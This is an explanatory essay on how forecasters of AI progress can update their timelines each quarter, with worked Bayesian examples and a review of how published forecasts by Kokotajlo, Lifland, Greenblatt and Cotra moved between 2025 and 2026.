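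| Uplift from a randomised comparison, or progress measured by outsiders with access to company data | 1.04–1.2 in METR's follow-up trial, which is probably too low | Far enough to change the weights on the models within a quarter |
| Research taste compared with human experts | Level with experts on tasks with checkable answers | Far for takeoff speed, much less for the AC date |
| Success rates on companies' real tasks | 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes | Moderately, if the method and mix of tasks stay the same |
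| Automation index | 26% in August 2026 | A little |
| Staff surveys | About 12 in October 2026 | A little, and only for the growth rate |
| Revenue | Tripled at Anthropic in early 2026 | A little, mainly for the AC date |
| Declared thresholds | OpenAI's High level in November 2026 | Hardly at all beyond the test results behind them |
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic | Hardly at all |

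A forecaster shouldn't treat changes in the automation index, staff surveys and code share as independent evidence. If a company gives its engineers a better model and a larger budget for agents, all three will probably rise in the same month, even if human review or a shortage of chips for experiments keeps research from speeding up.

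## A quarterly rule for updating the baseline

The forecaster updates the baseline on a fixed date each quarter. If she revised it only after striking results, she would miss the evidence from uneventful months. A fixed date also stops her from picking the moment that suits her view. At each update, she sorts the quarter's evidence, re-estimates the models' parameters, and reweights the models by how well each one predicted what happened.

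The cut-off for evidence should be as firm as the date of the update. Lifland and colleagues published their second-quarter update in August 2026, partly because other publications took priority. Such a delay does little harm if the forecaster still stops counting evidence at the end of June. Otherwise, dramatic events in July can decide the second-quarter result.

### Recording expectations

Before the quarter begins, she writes down an expected value and an interval for each indicator under each model, along with the source she will use. In the worked mixture, coding uplift at the end of June 2027 is 2.3 on the moderate path and 3.1 on the fast path. If AI's contribution (uplift minus one) has a standard error of 0.7 doublings under each model, covering both measurement error and the spread between simulations, the 80% intervals for uplift are 1.7 to 3.4 for the moderate model and 2.1 to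 4.9 for the fast one.

A reading of 3 is inside both intervals. It is about 1.5 times as probable under the fast model, so it would raise that model's weight from 40% to 50%. If she had recorded only the central values, she might abandon the moderate model because the reading is almost exactly on the fast path.

One reader asked the AI Futures Project for a public record of this kind, listing small milestones, when named forecasters expected each one, and when it happened. He worried that without one, nobody could test the group's model until an AC arrived or 2031 ended.

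The recorded predictions must stay fixed until she has compared them with the evidence. If she first refits both models to the new quarter, both will match it, and she will not learn which was better.

### Sorting the evidence

A forecast can change for several reasons, and only some of them concern the world.

| What arrives | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| New data | A newly released model's time horizon | Re-estimate parameters, then reweight the models |
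| Corrected measurement | METR's March 2026 fix, which cut recent horizons by up to 20% | Replace the old values and redo the earlier quarters |
| Model fix | Adding the time needed for training runs | Rerun the old data and report the shift separately |
| Changed definition | Moving from the superhuman coder to the AC | Restate the old forecast before comparing it |
| Other people's opinions | Company researchers who expect automated research soon | Count only the evidence she doesn't already have |

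Correcting a time horizon estimate can change it by as much as the difference between two growth trends over a quarter. A 20% cut lowers the estimate by 0.32 doublings, which is also the gap after one quarter between forecasts that assume seven-month and four-month doubling times. A forecaster who mistakes the correction for slower progress could therefore choose the wrong trend.

She can separate the effects by running the old model on the old data, then on the new data, and finally running the new model on the new data. The shift between the first two runs comes from new evidence about AI, and the rest comes from her changes to the model. The AI Futures Project listed its reasons for the first-quarter 2026 revision, including a new METR test suite, newly tested systems and a lower requirement for an AC. But the post gives only the total shift, so readers can't tell how much of it came from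 faster progress.

Opinions are the easiest evidence to count twice. The same post gives a little weight to company researchers who keep predicting that automated AI research will come soon. If nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least weak evidence for it. The argument is sound, but once a forecaster has allowed for a colleague's view, hearing it again adds little unless the colleague has seen new private data since. Forecasters who defer to each other can also keep updating on the same judgement for several quarters without anyone learning anything.

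### A noisy quarter and an established trend

Suppose earlier data give a doubling time of 5.5 months for time horizons, with a standard error of 0.25 in the natural logarithm, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value is between 4.3 and 7.1 months. The latest quarter on its own implies a doubling time of 3 months, but with a standard error of 0.5, so the corresponding range is 1.8 to 4.9 months.

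The best combined estimate weights each logarithm by one over its squared error. The weights are 1/0.25² = 16 for the earlier data and 1/0.5² = 4 for the new quarter, or 80% and 20%:

log(new estimate) = 0.8 × log(5.5) + 0.2 × log(3)

The new estimate is 4.9 months, with an error of 0.22. Statisticians call this kind of update shrinkage, because it pulls the noisy value towards the established one. A milestone ten doublings away moves from 55 months away to 49. Using the quarter's figure alone would have moved it to 30.

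If the doubling time never changes, the forecaster should give each new quarter less than the initial 20% weight as data accumulate. If another quarter also implies 3 months with the same error, the estimate falls to 4.5 months, and after four such quarters it is 4.1. By then the latest quarter has a weight of 12.5%, and after ten it would have 7%. If the doubling time can drift, old data become less relevant, and she should widen the error on the earlier estimate a little before each update. Allowing for a typical drift of 10% a quarter keeps the newest quarter's weight at about 18% indefinitely.

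The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one quarter to the next. If METR's tasks favour recent models, four quarters of data will all contain the same error, and averaging won't remove it.

### How long two trends take to separate

A time horizon that doubles every 7 months goes through 0.43 doublings in a quarter, compared with 0.75 for one that doubles every 4 months. The difference is 0.32 doublings after one quarter and 1.3 after four.

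A single measurement can realistically be off by a whole doubling. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that it attributed to noise from limited test data. That limit is about two doublings above the estimate, so if it marks the edge of a 95% interval, the standard error on that side is about one doubling.

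The table shows how strongly a measurement that falls exactly on the true trend favours that trend. It assumes that the starting level is known and that errors are normally distributed.

| Months elapsed | Difference in doublings | Likelihood ratio if the error is one doubling | Likelihood ratio if the error is half a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
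| 12 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 27 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 6.4 | about 1,700 |

If the measurement error is one doubling, a forecaster who picks the trend nearer to the measurement will be wrong 44% of the time after one quarter and about 25% of the time after a year. Halving the error helps as much as waiting twice as long, so better measurement is the only way to learn quickly. The largest ratios in the table are too high because a normal distribution leaves out the chance that the measurement itself is flawed.

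### Bayes' rule with a chance of error

Bayes' rule gives the new odds between two models as the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To allow for a false reading, let *a* be the chance that the measurement is an artefact, meaning that its value comes from a flaw in the method. Let *f* and *m* be the probabilities of the observation under the fast and moderate models if the measurement is sound, and *q* its probability if the measurement is an artefact. Then

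new odds = old odds × ((1 − *a*)*f* + *aq*) / ((1 − *a*)*m* + *aq*)

Suppose a company reports surprisingly high uplift. If the measurement is sound, the report had a 50% chance under the fast model and 10% under the moderate one, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The fast model's weight would rise from 40% to 77%. Now suppose there was a 20% chance of a flawed method, which would produce such a report half the time whichever model is right. The ratio becomes

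(0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50%) / (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%) = 2.8

and the weight rises only to 65%.

The report also raises the chance that its result is an artefact of a flawed method from 20% to 32%, because a flawed method produces high readings more often than a sound one does on average. If outsiders later confirm the method, the fast model's weight should rise to 77%, and if they find a flaw, the weight should return to 40%.

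More extreme readings don't overcome this doubt. If an artefact is as likely as the fast model to produce the reading, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*a*, which is 5 here, even if the reading is almost impossible under the moderate model. A forecaster can therefore gain more from seeking a second measurement by a different method, which can reduce *a*, than from collecting more results of the same kind.

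She should set *a* before seeing the result, using known weaknesses of the method. Infobae reports some that METR named in its November estimate of progress at Anthropic. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The index could still exaggerate improvement even if its confidence interval were narrow.

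### Indicators that move together

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several indicators only if their errors are independent under each model. Suppose the automation index, staff surveys and the share of code written by AI each favour the fast model by a factor of 2. Multiplying them gives 8, which raises the weight on the fast model from 40% to 84%. But these three indicators tend to rise together, and if they carry the same information, the combined ratio is only 2 and the weight rises to 57%.

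With *n* equally noisy indicators and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the effective number of indicators is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three indicators with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones. The combined likelihood ratio is 2^1.15, or 2.2, and the weight is 60%. Nobody knows these correlations precisely, so a simpler rule is to group indicators that share a cause or a source and use one likelihood ratio for each group. ECI and time horizons would form one group, and the three measures from inside a company would form another.

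### Why the same result can move forecasters in opposite directions

If there are only two models and everyone agrees on the likelihoods, evidence moves every forecaster in the same direction. With three or more models, evidence can favour a middle model and pull forecasters towards it from both sides.

Lifland made this point about METR's 2025 finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, or perhaps every four months on recent data. At the time, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and Lifland thought he should go slightly lower. Lifland was at 20–25% and expected to stay about the same, but he thought anyone at 10% or below should probably go higher. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* also treated the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts and objected to readers who took it as proof that AGI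 was less than five years away.

Suppose the probability of AGI by a certain date is 2% under a slow model, 22% under a middle model and 65% under a fast model. A new result has a 60% chance of occurring under the middle model and a 20% chance under each of the others.

| Forecaster | Weights before (slow, middle, fast) | AGI by the date, before | Weights after | AGI by the date, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
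| Expects fast progress | 10%, 20%, 70% | 50% | 7%, 43%, 50% | 42% |
| In between | 30%, 50%, 20% | 25% | 15%, 75%, 10% | 23% |
| Expects slow progress | 80%, 15%, 5% | 8% | 62%, 35%, 4% | 11% |

Whether a result is "bullish" or "bearish" therefore depends on the forecaster. A forecaster who reads that others have shortened their timelines after a report should work out what the report implies for her weights before shortening her own timelines.

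### Time without the event

If a milestone hasn't arrived, that counts against the models in which it was likely to have arrived by now. In the worked mixture, the probability of an AC by the end of 2027 is 30% under the fast model and 5% under the moderate model. If 2027 ends without an AC, the fast model's weight falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95), or 33%. The mixture's probability of an AC by the end of 2028 falls from 27% to 14%, and its median moves from early 2031 to early 2032.

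The loss of weight averages less than two percentage points a quarter over the year, so it is easy to leave out. But the forecaster should make this adjustment only once. If she has already used an uplift reading well below the AC threshold, and its likelihood included simulations in which the AC had arrived, that reading already accounts for the fact that no AC exists.

### Revisions one can foresee

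If a forecaster knows that she will probably raise a probability next quarter, she may need to raise it today. Her current probability should equal the average of her possible future ones, each weighted by its chance. Suppose she now puts the chance of an AC by the end of 2028 at 40% and sees a 70% chance that she will move to 45% next quarter. Her estimate must then fall to about 28%, on average, in the other 30% of cases. If she can't think of any result that would lower it that far, 40% is already too low.

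This often happens with publication lags. A forecaster may know that a laboratory already uses a stronger model than the public one and that its release will raise the ECI. She should include the expected rise in her forecast now and, at release, treat only the difference between the actual and expected rise as news. The same goes for a known bug in the forecasting model or outdated data on chip spending. In August, for example, Halstead allowed for higher spending without waiting for someone to update the forecasting model's inputs, although his adjustments overall lowered its probability of an early AC.

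The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. In the worked mixture, there is an 85% chance that the AC doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, in which case the median moves about a year later if no other evidence comes in. The forecaster can foresee this likely delay but shouldn't move the median in advance, because the 15% chance of arrival balances it. A consistent forecaster's median can therefore slip a few months in most years.

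Her uncertainty can also grow in a given year, although it should fall on average. When a reader asked whether a year of data would narrow the forecast for an automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". But the group might become less confident if progress turned out slower, because the distribution has a long right tail.

### A test for excess movement

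We can use these rules to check for overreaction without knowing what the right forecast was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule from a sound starting point, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster whose probability keeps changing should therefore, on average, be getting more certain.

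Suppose a forecaster's quarterly probabilities for an AC by the end of 2028 are 20%, 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Squared change from the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Movement is 0.14, and uncertainty has risen by 0.08 instead of falling, so the excess is 0.14 − (−0.08) = 0.22. This looks like overreaction, but a single series is weak evidence.

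Augenblick and Rabin give an example with two fair coins and the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50%. This is movement of 0.06, and uncertainty has gone up, even though nobody has made a mistake. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero, and there is much less movement than uncertainty reduction. Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average.

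Under Augenblick and Rabin's general bound, a series that starts at 20% and runs until the outcome is known would need total movement above about 2.2 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence. Total movement for the series in the table would be 0.30 if the AC arrived in time and 0.50 if it didn't. For a pooled test, they recommend total movement of at least 3, which would take more than 20 series like this one. Those series would also have to be independent, but one forecaster's probabilities for the AC, SAR and TED-AI tend to move together.

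Too little movement is even harder to detect. If a politician will lose an election only if he makes a gaffe, his chances of winning rise slightly each day he avoids one, and they can climb from 50% to 100% with almost no measured movement. A forecaster who barely changed her view for a year may also have had good reasons.

The test also doesn't work on a series of expected dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, unless we know how uncertain a person was, any series of her expected values, however erratic, could be very likely under rational updating. Adding up the years by which a forecaster's mean arrival date has moved therefore can't show that she overreacted. The test works only if she has published probabilities for a fixed event.

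The test is informative in large samples. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to the probabilities that more than 3,000 participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament gave for nearly 300 events. They found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, which is more than plausible reporting errors could explain.

Their simulations suggest that underweighting one's existing view is a more worrying mistake than exaggerating new signals. If people exaggerated each of 20 signals by a quarter, movement was 27% greater than it should have been. If they instead cut the weight of their existing view by a quarter at each update, movement was almost two and a half times what it should have been. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that someone who underweights past evidence in this way ends up with beliefs that follow the latest signals. The written baseline protects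 against this because each update has to start from last quarter's numbers, not from the forecaster's memory of them.

### Small and frequent updates

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that people who updated more often were more accurate in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) also examined the size of the updates. It used forecasts by 515 people on 481 mostly geopolitical questions from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Half of the questions stayed open for less than 81 days. Participants worked alone and could revise their forecasts at any time. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other, so that the same forecasts weren't used to measure both.

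They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always forecasting 50% gets 0.5.

| Updating habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points each time. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, later made about five forecasts per question and changed the probability by 11 points each time. People who often re-entered the same probability were slightly less accurate, so reluctance to change doesn't explain the superforecasters' advantage.

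Small updaters did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their results don't show that forecasters should simply make their updates smaller. Frequent updaters, by contrast, improved as questions went on. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every update 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making updates 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have benefited from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones.

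That seems to conflict with the excess movement in tournament forecasts. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a likely explanation. It found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A tournament forecaster could do both on the same question, moving too much on early news and then too little when the answer became fairly clear.

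This argues against discounting all new evidence about AI timelines equally. One more time-horizon measurement is a weak signal, and most people probably need to react to it less than they feel inclined to. If a randomised trial showed that AI had tripled the speed of a laboratory's engineers, that would be a strong signal, and reacting too little would be a bigger risk than reacting too much.

The tournament also differs from AI forecasting in important ways. Its questions usually resolved within months, so participants learned from their scores, whereas nobody has yet been scored on an AC forecast. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where evidence comes in a few large steps, as in drug trials. They doubt that gradual events explain their findings, since the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. However, a takeoff driven by a few unreleased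 models could be more like a drug trial.

### When to revise early

Shrinkage protects against noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change. Suppose the true doubling time suddenly falls to 3 months when the forecaster's estimate is 5.5. Even if every quarter's data give exactly 3, her estimate will still be 4.1 after a year, so a takeoff that lasts a year will end before her estimate catches up. Her four quarterly forecasts will have added up to about 2.5 doublings, compared with four in reality, so AI will have improved almost three times as much as she predicted.

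She therefore needs conditions for revising between the fixed dates, and she should write them down before anything dramatic happens. A reasonable threshold for new evidence is a likelihood ratio of 3 after allowing for artefacts, which would raise the fast model's weight from 40% to 67%. Under the assumptions above, a single time horizon would almost never meet this threshold, but independent measurements of research speed from inside a company could.

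Repeated misses are another good reason. If her 80% intervals are right, an indicator has a 2% chance of landing beyond the same end of its interval in two successive quarters. When that happens, she should stop shrinking towards the old trend and ask whether that trend has ended. But with five separate indicators, the chance that at least one misses twice in this way by chance is almost 10%, so she should also look for a cause.

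A known cause can justify an early revision even with little data. Bengio and two colleagues did something similar in 2025 when they updated the International AI Safety Report without waiting for the next annual edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes the latest gains largely to new training techniques for reasoning, not to larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% within the year. For a forecaster whose model tied progress mainly to the size of training runs, the change in the cause of progress would have mattered more than the score.

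Some revisions are needed before the next quarterly update for reasons other than the pace of AI. If fixing a bug moves the median by more than about six months, leaving the old figure up for another ten weeks misleads readers. If the forecast assumes no pause in AI development and one occurs, that also calls for an immediate note, although the conditional probabilities may stay the same.

A large change after any of these does not prove that the earlier forecast was bad. Zvi wrote in November that people who made major updates on METR's report were probably right to do so but must have made a mistake before. That is often true, especially if the evidence was available earlier. But events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and when one does, the forecaster must move from 5% to 100%. Fear of looking mistaken is a common reason for updating too little.

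An unscheduled revision doesn't replace the quarterly one. The forecaster records the evidence she used, changes only the parts of the forecast it affects, and writes new expected values for the rest of the quarter. At the quarterly revision, she leaves that evidence out of the likelihood ratios, along with any later news stories that only repeat it.

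## How published forecasts moved from April 2025 to August 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough dated forecasts for others to see how they update. Both moved their median dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. They use "AGI" to mean roughly TED-AI.

| Date | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
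| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Judgement (Kokotajlo); model fixes and new data (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | New data (Kokotajlo); a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little real change |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029† | Mid-2033† | New data, a new task suite and judgement |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 or sooner | About four years after Kokotajlo's | New methods and judgement |

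† Arithmetic from a shift of about 1.5 years.

In July 2025, Lifland reacted to corrections in the *AI 2027* timelines model and to METR's trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose case for later dates he broadly accepted. In November, Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

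Some of the movement is just rounding. When a forecast gives only a year, AI Futures Project records it as the middle of that year, so Lifland's median appears to move six months earlier between November and January, though he probably just stated it more precisely.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about three years away in April 2025 and at most two and a half years away in August 2026. Over those 16 months, his expected wait shortened by perhaps eight months.

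### The December 2025 model

The forecasts for full coding automation moved similarly. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. From December, both forecasters forecast the Automated Coder (AC) instead.

| Date | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

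Lifland's coding date thus moved about two years later during 2025. The switch to the easier milestone hid part of the delay.

Little of this shift came from new evidence about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) added five years to the forecast date for a superhuman coder, but only 0.6 of those years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The 0.6 reflected only horizons at 80% success, where Claude Opus 4.5 had done less well than at 50%.

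Kokotajlo was uneasy about the result. He felt that an AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five, but he mostly deferred to the model. He thought the recent speed-up in time horizons would probably fade within a year or two, and wrote in advance that he would expect an AC sooner if the trend continued at its current pace.

He made one avoidable mistake by not moving his forecast partway toward earlier dates at once. He had private information that pointed to them, planned to return to it within three months, and already expected it to shorten his timeline.

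### The April 2026 revision

In April, AI Futures Project listed several reasons for its earlier dates. It had switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also thought an AC would need an 80% horizon of one year of human work, down from three.

A constant-growth calculation roughly shows how much each of his changes mattered. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a work-year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three work-years then requires a 4,000-fold increase, or almost 12 doublings, while reaching one work-year requires about 10.4.

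| Kokotajlo's assumptions | Months to AC, constant doubling time | Months to AC, each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years, 5.5-month doubling time | 66 | 43 |
| 3 work-years, 4-month doubling time | 48 | 32 |
| 1 work-year, 4-month doubling time | 42 | 29 |

With a constant doubling time, faster growth saves 18 months and the lower requirement saves about six more. The split depends on which change is applied first. If he had lowered the requirement first, that would have saved almost nine months and faster growth about 16, but the total would still be 24.

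The full model moved his median by only about a year and a half, partly because its horizon trend steepens. In the last column, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, which was the December model's median steepness. The final doublings are so short that removing one or two of them saves less than three months. The total saving is 14 months.

Counting the last column from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, gives September 2029 before the revision and July 2028 after it. These dates are very close to Kokotajlo's published medians, but partly by luck, because the full model also includes slower growth in compute and staff, which delays the AC, and AI's growing help with research, which brings it forward.

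The forecasters shortened the doubling time partly because new models had continued the fast trend, but also because the new task suite gave faster growth than the old one and they had reanalysed existing results. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement as a judgement, based on how impressive he found Opus 4.6. That was separate evidence if the model was more useful than its measured horizon indicated, but if he was impressed mainly by the length of the tasks it could do, he counted the same evidence twice, because the trend already included its horizon.

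Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, although he cut his doubling time by only one month, to 4.5 months. He thinks an AC needs a far longer horizon, which he estimated in August at 130 work-years. That horizon is about 17 doublings away, so cutting a month from each doubling moves a constant-growth forecast 17 months earlier.

### The August 2026 revision

AI Futures Project described the timelines in its August forecasts as only slightly shorter, but Kokotajlo's AC median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. The main change was to the method, which now used coding uplift and revenue as well as time horizons.

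The new assumption that nobody slows development may also have made some dates earlier without any change in expected technical progress. The effect was probably small, because some of the authors had already assumed this, but the group did not publish an estimate.

News about particular models mattered less. In the discussion of the post by Lifland and colleagues, a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra, which was not yet public, had influenced the forecast. A co-author replied that it hadn't, because the forecasters already expected a stronger model every few months. This reasoning is sound, since a release that is roughly on trend gives little reason to change the forecast.

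### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario gave the group another way to update. The forecasters stretch its schedule according to the pace they measure. The scenario starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, and they place its AC at the start of 2027. The formula is

arrival date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

| Pace relative to the scenario | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
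| 70% | October 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 60% | March 2028 |

In August the group used 75%, up from 65% in February and near the lower end of a new 70–90% range. It rounded the resulting date to mid-2027.

The formula assumes that the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the projected start of takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August formula leaves out that adjustment, so its mid-2027 date is probably too early even if the 75% figure is right.

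The pace measured in 2025 and early 2026 is also weak evidence about takeoff, even if it closely matches the scenario. The scenario has fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and explosive progress afterwards, and a moderate model could match the ordinary period just as well.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

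Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave a lower result. That choice is reasonable, since most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute.

Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from changes to the grading rather than faster progress. In August the group dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, had been far behind schedule. The group kept public concern about AI in the average, although it was the scenario's worst prediction. One author later suggested excluding it, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Excluding it would raise the measured pace again.

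Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors chose what they thought most likely for the scenario's broad course of events, then had to fill in many details that were each unlikely. For example, the exact goals of the scenario's AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. The broad quantities are therefore the fairest test of the scenario, and uplift is the most important of them for the feedback loop.

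### The shortfall in uplift

Putting uplift's pace of 17% into the formula would delay the AC until mid-2035, so critics had good reason to object to the average.

But the 17% understates how much uplift grew because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland replied on Second Thoughts, the scenario's starting value was too high. For example, if the scenario predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 and uplift actually rose from 1 to 1.25, it would be only 0.05 above the scenario's starting point, or 17% of the predicted 0.3 increase. But it would have grown by 0.25, or 83% of the predicted increase.

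A low starting point delays the forecast milestones without necessarily spacing them further apart. The authors thought uplift in late 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the scenario, some eight months earlier. If uplift grows at the expected rate from there, the AC arrives around September 2027. This reply addresses much of the objection, but it depends on unreliable estimates of uplift in both periods.

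The February grading also provided a clearer test. A central run of the old forecasting model at the scenario's speed reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. In November, METR's best published horizon was about one working week at the easier 50% success rate. Unless a newer AI model does far better, time horizons will end the year well behind the scenario.

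### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Greenblatt also moved towards later dates in 2025 and reversed in 2026, but he published probabilities for a fixed date.

| When he gave the forecast | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% |
| August 2025 | 15% |
| April 2026 | Just under 30% |

He explained the first change in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had thought it fairly plausible that more reinforcement learning and larger training runs would bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. In a reply to a reader, quoted by Redwood Research, he added that most of the revision came from the year's overall evidence and that GPT-5's release mainly prompted him to write it up.

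Time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer trend. Greenblatt thought much of this speedup might be a single jump when OpenAI released o3, so he projected a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years.

He then worked backwards from automation by 2029. AI would probably need to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would require horizons to double every 96 days. He gave this a 25% chance. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research roughly three to 18 months after that.

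In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although this was for the 50% horizon and on a changed task suite. To reach his figure of 170 days, Greenblatt had given a lot of weight to an older trend that no longer held.

Faster time-horizon growth explains only part of Greenblatt's reversal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update calculated that, with a 125-day doubling time, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks about six months earlier than Greenblatt had forecast in August, but Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved about two years. The rest presumably reflects a shorter expected gap between month-long tasks and full automation, or further acceleration along the way.

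Both changes were moderate. Under Bayes' rule, a drop from 25% to 15% requires evidence that is about 1.9 times as likely if automation does not arrive by the end of 2028 as if it does. The rise from 15% to 29% requires evidence about 2.3 times as likely if automation does arrive by then. Forecasters should expect moderate evidence in both directions over 16 months.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

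On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and later corrected it to 12, so the model had already reached half of Cotra's median.

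Cotra traced the low forecast to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours. She had added a little to that because growth might have sped up. From the same starting point, other doubling times would have given very different forecasts.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
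| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She concluded that the most recent year would have been the best guide. She had also counted from the start of January instead of Opus 4.5's release on 24 November, which left out more than a month of growth.

In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Extending her January percentiles with a lognormal distribution gives this only about a 1% chance. That is a very large change in seven weeks, given how uncertain the estimate for Opus 4.6 was. But she also had evidence from agents that had written browsers and compilers, which would take people weeks or months.

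METR's November figure of about a working week (40 hours) matches her January 80th percentile and is well below her March guess. It comes from a different set of tasks, and a newer model could raise it before the year ends. So far, her January forecast looks too low, but her March correction may have been too large.

### Larger groups of forecasters

Cotra's forecast missed even though she is a skilled forecaster. She had come third among 421 participants in a survey that asked for predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median answers with what happened.

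| Measure | Latest value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

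The group's forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but even threefold growth from the correct $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

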